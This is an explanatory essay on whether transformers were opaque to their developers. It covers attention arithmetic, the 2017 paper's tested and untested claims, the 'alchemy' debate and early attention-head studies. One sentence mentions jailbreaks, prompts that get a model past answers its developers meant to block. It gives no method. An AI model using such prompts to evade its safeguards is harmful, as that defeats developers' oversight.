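# Were the first transformers already opaque to their developers, and what is understood about them now?

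## What a transformer computes, and what it would mean to understand one

A transformer is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers learned from examples. Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues at Google designed it for machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reported that it translated better than earlier systems and took a fraction of the computation to train. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use variants of the same design. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. A chatbot writes an answer by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

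The people who make these models often say they do not understand them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that this was almost unprecedented for a technology. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also said that interpretability, the research into what trained networks represent and compute, remains unsolved. People were still saying this in 2026, when The New York Times published the article that beSpacific excerpted as *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem*.

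In a letter to President Biden in November 2023, and later in evidence to the UK Parliament, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that AI models had been described as black boxes but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Yudkowsky and Soares recount the responses in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that tries to work out how trained networks function internally, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter, admitted he hadn't proofread it and called the statement "clearly incorrect". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, conceded when pressed that it was untrue. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, also quotes Nanda as calling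 the claim "massively against the scientific consensus".

Andreessen Horowitz made its statement to argue against regulation, and Amodei made his to argue for more interpretability research, a field in which Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage. Only the firm's claim failed to hold up under questioning, and two of the people who signed it helped to discredit it. Still, Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". Whether that description is fair depends on what there is to understand, starting with the part that people write themselves.

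### What people write and what training fills in

Programmers specify which lists of numbers a transformer multiplies and adds, and in what order, but not the values of most of those numbers. The unspecified numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how they get their values. Nobody knows how to choose good ones in advance, so researchers start with random weights, feed in text and have the model predict the next word. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. A large model makes trillions of predictions during training. Training the smaller of the two main translation models of 2017 took twelve hours on eight processors. It ran for 100,000 steps, each on a batch of sentence pairs with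 about 25,000 words or word pieces in each language.

People also wrote the training algorithm and can read every line of it, but they didn't write what the model learns. In Amodei's example, a video game character speaks because a programmer wrote that into the program. A transformer's code, by contrast, contains no grammar rules or list of capital cities. Whatever a trained model has of either is in its weights, which were set by a long series of small corrections, with no record of what each one was for. Amodei adds in a footnote that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the model's mechanisms emerge from these. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing tomatoes, which one can water and weed without knowing how a tomato plant works.

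### One word's way through the network

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) ask why a model would continue "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have", when the nearest noun is plural. The model computes the next word from the state it has built up at the last one, so explaining the choice means tracing how the state at "Impressionists" was built.

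The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this example treats each word as one token. It looks up each token in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In the 2017 model each embedding has 512 entries, and training sets their values along with all the other weights. The program then adds a second vector that encodes the word's place in the sentence, because the model has no other built-in record of word order. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every later part of the network adds its output. At this stage the vector at "Impressionists" depends only on that word and its place. For the model to choose "has", information about "report" must reach that position.

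Attention moves it. An attention head is a unit that, for each position, computes how much to take from the other positions and copies information from them. Three weight matrices (tables of trained numbers) turn the vector at each position into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at "Impressionists" with the key at every position up to and including its own. The better the match, the more of that position's value it copies. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation in one line:

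Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values of all positions. QKᵀ is the table of scores obtained by taking the dot product of every query with every key, and d_k is the number of entries in each query or key. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

In a small example with invented numbers, d_k is 4 and only two words matter. The query at "Impressionists" is (2, 0, 0, 0). The key of "report" is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the key of "Impressionists" is (0, 2, 0, 0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives a raw score of 4 for "report" and 0 for "Impressionists". Dividing these by √d_k, which is 2, gives 2 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 1, then divides both by their total, 8.39, to get shares of about 0.88 and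 0.12. Researchers call these shares attention weights, which is confusing because the network computes them afresh for every sentence, whereas the trained weights stay fixed.

To keep the example short, suppose each value has only two entries, with (1, 0) for "report" and (0, 1) for "Impressionists". The head's output is 0.88 times the value of "report" plus 0.12 times the value of "Impressionists", or (0.88, 0.12). If the first entry stands for "singular" and the second for "plural", the head has carried mostly "singular" to the position where the model has to predict a verb. Without the division by 2, the shares would have been 0.98 and 0.02.

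The output is a weighted average of a kind statisticians had used for half a century. Cosma Shalizi, in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), identifies the method as kernel smoothing, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed independently in 1964. It estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on those from similar cases. Shalizi also objects to the name "attention", because human attention is selective and this procedure gives some weight to everything available.

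Each layer of the 2017 model has eight heads, which work side by side with queries and keys of 64 entries. A further matrix converts their results back to vectors of 512 entries, and these go into the residual stream. Next comes the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the current vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of trained constants. The layer has 2,048 neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its own column of W₁, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The final value is its activation, or how strongly it fires. Each neuron also has a fixed vector, a row of W₂, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the layer's output. An activation of 3 therefore adds three times the vector, and an activation of zero adds nothing. Ferrando and colleagues explain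 that one can think of the columns of W₁ as pattern detectors and the rows of W₂ as what the layer adds to its output when those patterns appear.

Attention and feed-forward layers alternate up the network. The translation model has two stacks that each repeat this pattern six times, one to process the source sentence and one to write the translation. Most language models since have kept only the writing stack. After the top layer, a matrix turns the vector at "Impressionists" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "has" scores 5 and "have" scores 3, then "has" is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as "have".

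All these parts add their outputs to the stream, so the final score of "has" is a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this slightly.) Anyone with the weights can therefore calculate exactly how much each part contributed directly to the difference between the scores of "has" and "have". This still leaves much unexplained, because what a head adds in the fifth layer depends on what the four layers below it have added to the stream.

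### Four questions about a trained model

"Nobody understands how it works" can mean that nobody understands the arithmetic a transformer performs, the mechanism it has learned, why its design works, or how it will behave. A transformer can be opaque in one of these respects and clear in another. The year before the transformer appeared, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers used "interpretability" for several ideas at once, and distinguished three kinds of transparency that help separate these questions.

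The arithmetic is the easiest part of a transformer to understand. The formulas on the previous pages describe all of it except some constants and the normalisation step, and anyone who has the weights can recompute any output. For a commercial model, that is usually only the company, but outsiders are limited by secrecy rather than by a lack of understanding. Lipton sets a stricter standard, simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Even the 2017 model fails this standard. From the published sizes, one layer of the stack that processes the source sentence has about 1.05 million weights in its attention matrices and 2.1 million in its feed-forward layer, so six layers need about 19 million multiplications for a single word. At one per second without stopping, a person would need about seven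 months. They could follow every step and would still probably know no more about grammar in the network than when they started.

Shalizi had a milder version of this experience. After roughly three decades of reading about and programming neural networks, Shalizi went through the 2017 paper several times and followed the mathematics, but could not see what attention was supposed to be doing.

The worked example was easier to understand than a trained network because its numbers came with labels. The first entry of the value vector, for example, stood for "singular". Nobody labels the numbers in a trained network, and some of them may have no individual meaning to label. If we swap the first two entries in the query and in both keys of the example, the query becomes (0, 2, 0, 0), the keys become (0, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0), and the scores are still 4 and 0. Shalizi gives the general form.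 Suppose u and v are the vectors at two positions, and w₁ and w₂ are the matrices that make the query and the key. If we multiply both matrices by any rotation o, the score becomes (o w₁u) · (o w₂v) = uᵀw₁ᵀ(oᵀo)w₂v. For a rotation oᵀo cancels out, so the score does not change. Infinitely many different sets of weights therefore make exactly the same predictions, and a single entry of a query has no meaning by itself. Neurons differ because each has its own cut-off at zero, so a rotation that mixed them would change the output. Ferrando and colleagues note that this makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own, though it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

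The learned mechanism is the procedure that the trained weights carry out. A model that continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" might have found the grammatical subject and matched its number, or it might just have matched the first noun in the sentence. Both rules give "has", so the output cannot show which one the model used. They give different verbs after "In the galleries a report about the Impressionists", where matching the subject gives "has" and matching the first noun gives "have". But a model might also use both rules, or neither. To identify the procedure, researchers have to find the heads and neurons responsible and check what happens when they alter them.

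Lipton's nearest term is decomposability, which means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares give Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an example of a machine that met this standard. They say its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because otherwise they would not have put the number in. They add that someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds wants to hear about the gears, not quantum fields, even though the fields govern the metal. In this comparison, a transformer's formulas correspond to the quantum fields. Amodei and Andreessen Horowitz directly contradict each other about the equivalent of the gears, because the firm's claim concerned the logic behind a model's conclusions rather than the multiplication. Explaining how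 a model processes one sentence is far less than explaining the whole model, which Nanda called "an incredibly ambitious task" in an AFP report that SpaceDaily carried in 2025.

A person could know a model's full mechanism and still wonder why training found it. The question of why the design works applies to every model made with it. Layer normalisation, for example, shifts and rescales the numbers in a vector so that their mean is 0 and their variance 1, and networks train more stably with it. Shalizi left it out of a sketch of the transformer because he did not feel "up to pretending to explain" why it should help. Vaswani and colleagues introduced their reason for dividing by √d_k with the words "We suspect". Lipton calls this kind of understanding algorithmic transparency. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, it can be proved that training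 arrives at a single best solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how the training procedures for deep networks worked or could guarantee in advance that they would succeed on a new problem.

Most users care about a model's behaviour, which can surprise even people who know a great deal about how the model works. Deep Blue's builders knew what its numbers meant, but they could not have predicted its next move without running it. If they could, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. A model can also do very well on tests while its developers know little about its mechanism, but the results apply only to cases like those tested. Lipton describes a model (not a transformer) that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the hospital data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used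 the predictions to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

People outside the laboratory often discover surprising behavior in language models. Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its developers meant to block, and says the only way to discover one is to try it. In 2024 people noticed that language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked why, the models gave reasons that all supported the wrong answer. Lipton calls this kind of verbal explanation post-hoc. It can be useful, as a doctor's explanation of a decision is to a patient, but in both cases it may not describe the process that led to the decision.

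Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Transluce, an independent research laboratory, investigated this error in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Transluce had collected the kinds of text that most strongly activated each part of the model, and had trained a second model to summarise them in English. While Llama compared 9.9 and 9.11, some of its most active parts were ones that usually responded to dates, to the attacks of 11 September 2001 or to Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, Llama gave the right answer. This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because changing a part changed the output as the researchers expected, but it covers only one mistake, which users had already found by asking.

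## 2017: What the transformer's authors knew, guessed and left unexamined

Researchers were calling neural networks for language black boxes before the transformer existed. The leading translation systems of early 2017 were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector called the hidden state after each word. Most also used attention, which let the part writing the translation draw on the hidden states at all the source words, but recurrence still produced those states. The usual design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose memory cells have gates that control when a cell takes in a new value, keeps the old one or clears it. As in a transformer, training sets the weights and nobody labels the entries of the vectors.

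### The recurrent networks it replaced

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, wrote that the source of the LSTM's performance remained "rather poorly understood". They trained small LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of each memory cell. Several cells had an obvious function. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended, in effect counting the characters. Others switched on inside quotation marks or code comments. The training algorithm passed corrections back over only 100 characters, yet one cell kept track of a quotation for about 230. Karpathy and colleagues guessed that such cells first develop on short passages and then carry over to longer ones.

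They also compared the LSTM with a table of statistics that predicts each character from the 20 before it. Their largest network predicted better than the table, especially when a character depended on text much further back, even though the network took up 11 megabytes and the table 3 gigabytes. This gave them some evidence of why the design worked, as well as of what the network had learned. They said they struggled to explain why the gates in the first layer behaved so differently from those in higher layers.

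Two years later, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) wrote in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* that "little is known" about what these models learn of the languages they translate. They used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal state. After training LSTM translation models on TED talks, they froze the weights and took the vector that each model computed for each source word. The probe then predicted the word's part of speech from that vector alone. For Arabic-to-English translation, it was right for about 80% of words when the model took in whole words, and for about 94% when the model built each word up from its characters.

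In two-layer models, the probe did better on vectors from the first layer than on those from the second, although adding the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that the lower layer represents the structure of words and the higher one more of their meaning. They found it harder to explain why models that translated Arabic into English had better vectors for recognising Arabic word forms than models that translated into German or Hebrew, even though English has much simpler word forms than either. The English models may have had better vectors because they translated better, but doing a task well doesn't guarantee good vectors, since a network that learned to copy Arabic extremely well had worse ones than the translation models. In all such experiments, a successful probe shows that the information is in the vector, but the network may never use it.

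In April 2017, OpenAI had better evidence that a network used a feature found inside it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Although the training data didn't mark which reviews were favourable, they found a single unit whose value followed the sentiment of the text so far. Using only that unit and a cut-off, they sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The network wrote praise when they held the unit at a positive value, and complaints with some favourable sentences mixed in when they held it at a negative one. This showed that the unit affected the output, which colouring the text or using a probe cannot establish.

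They had not planned the unit and could not explain it. In the paper they called it "an open question" why the network had learned the concept in such a neat form, and OpenAI's public announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), described the underlying phenomena as "more mysterious than clear". In a later analysis, which the software company Zuva summarises in *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, researchers removed the unit and found that a classifier could still detect sentiment almost as well. A hundred units picked at random worked better than the sentiment unit did. The rest of the network's state must therefore have held much of the same information, even though the sentiment unit was easy to read and could steer the output.

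The press had noticed the problem too. In April 2017, while the Google team was still working on the transformer, MIT Technology Review published *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight, 2017), which called deep learning "a particularly dark black box" and listed translation among its uses. Knight's main example was a network that Joel Dudley's team at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. It was surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to predict. "We can build these models," Dudley told Knight, "but we don't know how they work." Tommi Jaakkola, who works on machine learning at MIT, thought that one might be able to understand a very small network, but not one with thousands of units in each layer and perhaps hundreds of layers. In 2024 the same magazine published a similar complaint about the transformer's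 descendants, *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*.

After the transformer paper came out, *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (October 2017) still called recurrent networks black boxes, because each unit responds to many words and each word affects many units. The transformer therefore replaced one opaque kind of network with another, and its authors mainly claimed improvements in speed and quality.

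### What the authors could work out on paper

A recurrent network cannot start on the tenth word of a sentence until it has finished the ninth, so a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once spends much of its time idle. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to remove that wait. They compared attention with recurrence by counting operations, which they could do without training a model.

For a sentence of n words, each represented by a vector of d entries, attention compares every word with every other, which takes a number of multiplications that grows as n²d. In a recurrent layer the number grows as nd², because the layer multiplies a vector by a d-by-d matrix at every word. For 30 words and 512 entries, n²d is about 0.46 million and nd² about 7.9 million, so by this estimate the recurrent layer needs about 17 times as many multiplications. The two are equal at 512 words, and beyond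 that attention needs more. "Attention Is All You Need" noted that sentences in translation are usually shorter than this.

This comparison favors attention because it leaves out the feed-forward layer and the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. If we count those, one layer of the base model (the smaller of the two translation models) does about 95 million multiplications on the 30 words, while an LSTM layer of the same width does about 63 million. The transformer's advantage is that its layer can process all 30 positions at the same time, whereas a recurrent layer needs 30 steps, one after another.

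The paper also compares how far information must travel between words. For the first word of the sentence to influence the state at the last, a recurrent layer has to preserve information about the first word through 29 updates, while an attention head can copy that information across in one operation. Convolutional networks, the other main alternative in 2017, combine neighbouring words in small windows, so they need a stack of layers to connect distant ones.

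All of this follows from the formulas and holds for any weights, including random ones. To infer that the model would translate better, Vaswani and colleagues also needed the premise that shorter paths make relations between distant words easier to learn. They cited a 2001 study of recurrent networks for this premise, but did not separately test whether their model handled distant relations better than its rivals.

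### What they measured

The developers did test whether the transformer translated better than earlier systems, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4. The best earlier result, from several models working together, was 26.36. The smaller base model scored 27.3 with about a third of the lowest training computation they listed for any earlier system. From English to French, the base model did worse than several older systems, and only the larger one set a record.

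They trained 18 variants of the base model, most with one setting changed, to find out which parts mattered. This is a mild form of ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a model to see what changes. The selected scores below come from a separate English-to-German set that they used for development.

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (8 heads per attention block, 6 layers per stack) | 25.8 |
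| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 entries instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| 2 layers per stack | 23.7 |
| 8 layers per stack | 25.5 |
| 1,024 feed-forward neurons per layer instead of 2,048 | 25.4 |
| 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer | 26.2 |
| No dropout (randomly zeroing values during training) | 24.6 |
| Position vectors learned in training instead of fixed | 25.7 |

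A single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and too many heads also lowered the score. The authors kept the amount of computation constant by shrinking the keys and values as they added heads, so the single head had keys of 512 entries and each head in the 32-head model had keys of 16. The rows therefore compare ways of dividing the same amount of computation, and they don't isolate the effect of having more heads.

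Vaswani and colleagues gave one translation score per variant and didn't estimate how much it would vary if they retrained the same model. The 2.1-point gap between six layers and two is probably too large to be chance. The 0.1-point gap between learned and fixed position vectors could be chance, and they sensibly called those results "nearly identical". They also wrote that bigger models are better, "as expected". Most of their results fit this, but they did not comment on the eight-layer model, which scored 0.3 points below the six-layer one despite being slightly better at predicting the next token.

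Every variant in the table has both attention and feed-forward layers. *Attention Is All You Need* reports no model that omits feed-forward layers, layer normalisation or the division by √d_k, and the smallest feed-forward layer tried had half the usual number of neurons. The title refers to doing without recurrence, and the more literal claim that attention is sufficient by itself was not tested.

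"Attention Is All You Need" also tested the design on a second task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. It reports that a four-layer transformer performed "surprisingly well" after training on only about 40,000 sentences, with settings almost unchanged from translation. The researchers had no theory that could have predicted this and found it out by running the experiment.

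### What they guessed

"Attention Is All You Need" is fairly clear about which of its explanations are guesses, including the one for dividing by √d_k. Other researchers had found that attention based on plain dot products did worse than an older method when the keys were long. Vaswani and colleagues offered a partial explanation. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With 64 entries, a typical score is then about 8 away from zero, and when scores differ by that much, softmax gives nearly all the weight to the highest one.

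If two words have scores 8 apart, softmax gives the higher-scoring one a share of 0.9997, and a small change in the scores hardly moves it. Training corrects the scores based on how small changes in them affect the result, so it gets almost no signal here. Dividing the scores by √64, which is 8, leaves them 1 apart. The share is then 0.73, and the same small change in the original scores moves it about 70 times as much.

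The variance follows from simple algebra. The authors "suspect" that it accounts for the poor results, but they did not train a transformer without the division to check. The algebra also depends on queries and keys being independent, which is doubtful for most of training because training is meant to make some queries match some keys.

They used the word "hypothesized" about the position vectors, which they filled with sines and cosines of the word's place in the sentence at many different frequencies. For any frequency ω, place p and distance k,

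sin(ω(p + k)) = sin(ωp) cos(ωk) + cos(ωp) sin(ωk)

For a fixed distance k, the terms in k are constants, and the cosine has a similar formula. One matrix can therefore turn the vector for any position into the vector for the position k words later. A head could in principle learn to look three words back with a single set of weights that works anywhere in the sentence. The authors hypothesized that the model would learn this easily.

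Their measurements give the hypothesis little support. Learned position vectors, which start without this regularity, did just as well. Perhaps training creates something equivalent, or perhaps the model does not need it, and BLEU cannot distinguish the two. They kept the sines and cosines because these "may" help with sentences longer than any in the training data, but they reported no test of that idea either.

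"Attention Is All You Need" is less tentative about why several heads work better than one. It says that multiple heads let the model attend to different kinds of information at different positions, while with a single head "averaging inhibits this". This is plausible, but the evidence is that a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and that gap would be the same if the extra heads helped for some other reason. The paper gives no reason for some other choices, such as raising the learning rate, which scales the training updates, over the first 4,000 steps and then gradually lowering it. Other researchers later proposed explanations for this warm-up, for layer normalisation and for the benefits of size.

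### What they looked at inside the trained model

"Attention Is All You Need" discusses interpretability in one short paragraph, which suggests that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a "side benefit". The authors had some reason for optimism, because researchers can draw a head's attention weights for any sentence as lines between words, while the hidden state of a recurrent network is harder to draw.

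In an appendix, the authors printed three sets of these drawings, all from the fifth of the six layers that process the source sentence. In the first, many heads attend from the word "making" to "more difficult", which comes later in the sentence and completes the phrase. The second shows two heads "apparently" involved in working out what "its" refers to, and their attention from that word is very sharp. In the third, two heads have different patterns that seem related to the structure of the sentence. The authors concluded that the heads "clearly" learn to perform different tasks.

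The drawings establish that these heads behaved differently on these sentences. The rest is interpretation of a few examples that the authors selected, and they didn't count how often a head behaved the same way on other sentences. They also didn't alter anything to see what would happen. English-to-German translation offers an obvious test for "its", because German has different words for "its" depending on the grammatical gender of the noun it refers to. Disabling the two heads should make the model choose the wrong German word more often if they supply that noun, and make little difference if they don't.

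The lines also need careful interpretation because they show how much a head copies from a position, but not what it copies. And by the fifth layer, four layers of attention have already moved information between positions, so the vector at a noun may contain a good deal about its neighbours, and a head that attends to that position may be copying this information instead of information about the noun. Researchers began to test such interpretations of attention systematically in 2018.

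The base model has about 65 million weights and 144 attention heads. The stack that processes the source sentence has 48 heads, eight in each of its six layers. The stack that writes the translation has 96, because each of its six layers has eight heads for the translation so far and eight for the source sentence. The paper's drawings all come from the eight heads in a single layer of the first stack, about 6% of the total.

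The twelve feed-forward layers have 24,576 neurons in total, each with 512 incoming and 512 outgoing weights. These 25.2 million weights are about 39% of the model. The attention heads account for another 18.9 million, or 29%, and nearly all the rest are in the embedding table. As a check, by the same method, removing two layers from each stack should cut 14.7 million weights, and the four-layer model in the paper's ablation table is 15 million smaller.

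*Attention Is All You Need* did not show what any single neuron responds to, so the largest share of the model's weights went unexamined. This would not have seemed odd at the time in a paper about a translation system, and the authors published their code, so others could train the model and look for themselves. But the paper's suggestion that the transformer might be more interpretable rested on a small part of the model. *Neural Machine Translation*, a 2020 review written when the transformer had become the leading design, put understanding how such systems produce their translations first on its list of open problems. The reviewers wrote that this understanding was "still limited" despite many attempts.

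### How they arrived at the design

The authors' later accounts of the work describe a great deal of trial and error. In 2024 Aidan Gomez, an intern on the project, recalled the team trying every possible combination of components, removing and replacing parts and keeping what helped. He said that all the components of the transformer came out of this process. When the model did something counterintuitive, the cause could simply be a mistake in the masking, the step that stops the model from using output words it has not yet produced.

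Jakob Uszkoreit, who had proposed replacing recurrence with attention, said that such an idea needs very careful implementation, often by a few experienced "magicians", before it shows any sign of working. An early version of the model was only about as good as the LSTMs. It improved sharply after Noam Shazeer joined the project and rewrote the code. Team members later described his work with words such as "magic" and "alchemy". Llion Jones remembered that the team removed parts until a minimal model remained.

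The 2017 paper supports the accounts given seven years later, though stories of a famous invention told that long afterwards may be slightly embellished. In a footnote on who did what, the authors credit Niki Parmar with having "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". Very few of those can be among the 18 in the published table, so readers know much less than the team did about what failed.

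Working in this way, the team learned which components raised the score and which lowered it. Anyone who wants to build another translation system needs to know this, but it doesn't explain why a component helps. Researchers can also learn it without finding out what the trained heads and neurons are doing, because they only need to compare the scores of different variants.

### The quarrel about alchemy

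Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer on 6 December 2017 at NIPS, the main conference in machine learning. At the same conference, Ali Rahimi, another Google researcher, criticised the field in a speech accepting an award with Benjamin Recht for an older paper. "Machine learning has become alchemy," Rahimi said (Synced, 2017). He said researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. The speech received a 40-second ovation, according to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018).

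Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, replied within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers nearly always come before theorists, as they did with telescopes before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics, because theorists prefer simple problems and will not take on a complicated one until it matters in practice. He wrote that complaining about this was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, the physicist who later worked out the theory of heat engines.

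LeCun also argued that insisting on theory had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although in practice it often did. They turned to methods that had guarantees but worked less well. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

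The history supports LeCun's case for building things before one understands them, and the transformer is a strong example. If the Google team had waited for a theory of why attention trains well, someone else would have built it. But this does not answer Rahimi's factual claim, and LeCun did not try to. "Yes, we need better understanding of our methods," LeCun wrote, and he urged Rahimi to help supply it. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from 7 December, found good points in the reply but said LeCun ended up arguing against things Rahimi never said. Another blogger, in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), took "alchemy" as less of an insult, since alchemists made many useful discoveries. The blogger, who teaches cryptography, often compares people who made codes before the subject had a theory to alchemists.

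A few days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they meant above all "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run simple controlled experiments, as physicists do, and objected that in machine learning an experiment had come to mean beating a benchmark or "trying things until they work". They called the fact that a method worked "a justification of last resort". They also withdrew part of an example they had given of fragile training, in which a network failed after a change in how a program rounded numbers. The change had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, an ordinary software bug that made the program divide by zero.

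By this standard, "Attention Is All You Need" does fairly well in places. Most rows of its ablation table come from the kind of controlled experiment Rahimi and Recht wanted, with one setting changed and the rest held fixed. But the paper uses the results mainly to choose a design, and it tests almost none of its explanations.

Rahimi and Recht also wrote in the addendum that researchers adjust their networks until the standard training algorithms can fit them, so the surviving designs are the ones that happen to suit those algorithms. As a result, an algorithm that fits the training data faster can do worse on new data. The Google team trained all its variants with one standard algorithm, Adam, and kept what scored well. The transformer may train well with Adam partly because the team discarded the versions that did not.

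In his speech, Rahimi had singled out batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a network across a batch of training examples, as a method everyone used and nobody understood. According to the addendum, he was supposed to add that "it works amazingly well in practice" but panicked on stage and left it out. Every layer of the transformer uses a close relative, layer normalisation, and Vaswani and colleagues gave no reason for including it.

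## 2018 to 2020: Testing what the attention heads in translation models do

A year after the transformer paper, researchers still knew little about what went on inside the trained models. In November 2018, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks for language met in Brussels for the first BlackboxNLP workshop. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the meeting, describes two submissions on the transformer and remarks that, because the design was so new, little was known about why it performed so well. Over the next two years, several groups tested what individual attention heads did in models of the 2017 design.

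The encoder is the stack of layers that processes the source sentence, and the decoder is the stack that produces the translation. Encoder heads move information among the source words, decoder heads move it among the words translated so far, and cross-attention heads move it from the source sentence into the translation.

### Looking for grammar in the attention weights

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained base-size models to translate English into seven languages. The training data ranged from about 200,000 sentence pairs for Turkish to 51 million for Czech. Like the 2017 authors, they began by looking at pictures of encoder attention and concentrated on heads that were easy to read. They found four patterns across the models, with heads attending to the current word, the previous word, the next word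 or the end of the sentence.

None of these patterns requires grammar. To look for grammar, they tried to extract a dependency tree from each head. In such a tree, every word except one, the root, depends on another word, as an adjective depends on its noun. They treated a head's attention weights as the strengths of links between words and used a standard algorithm to find the tree with the strongest links, starting from the correct root. Then they compared these trees with ones linguists had drawn for 1,000 English sentences.

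The best of the 336 heads scored 38.87 out of 100. Random weights scored about 10, and a parser trained for the purpose scored 88. A rule that chains each word to its neighbour, using no grammar, scored 35.08, only slightly below the best head. One head in the Czech model also scored exactly 35.08, as a head would if it always attended to the next word. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, points out that the method assumes a single head contains the whole tree. If one head linked verbs to their subjects and another linked them to their objects, both would score badly.

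Raganato and Tiedemann also froze the encoders and trained probes on each layer. In the Czech model, precision for parts of speech reached 93% on the third layer and fell to 87% on the sixth. For tags that describe meaning, precision rose from 84% on the first layer to 86% on the sixth. Belinkov and colleagues had suggested the same order for recurrent translation models, with word structure in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones.

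For *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) trained six models to translate between English, French and German, each with 96 encoder heads, and charted the attention of every encoder head on ten sentences per language pair. In about two thirds of the heads, several words in a row attended to the same position. On a chart these runs look like the balusters of a staircase, and they often matched phrases, such as a noun with its article. One or two heads linked each word to other occurrences of the same word. For about a fifth of the heads, they found no clear pattern and had no hypothesis about what the heads did. They also noticed that a head usually behaved the same way on every sentence, which the 2017 authors had not checked.

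Someone who hopes to see phrases in a chart will probably see them, so Mareček and Rosa wrote a program that contained no grammar to look for them. For each word and head, it kept only the strongest attention weight. It treated every run of words that gave their strongest weight to the same word as a possible phrase, scored the phrase by the average weight, and added up the scores from all 96 heads. It then adjusted the scores so that short phrases had no advantage and searched for the tree made of the highest-scoring phrases.

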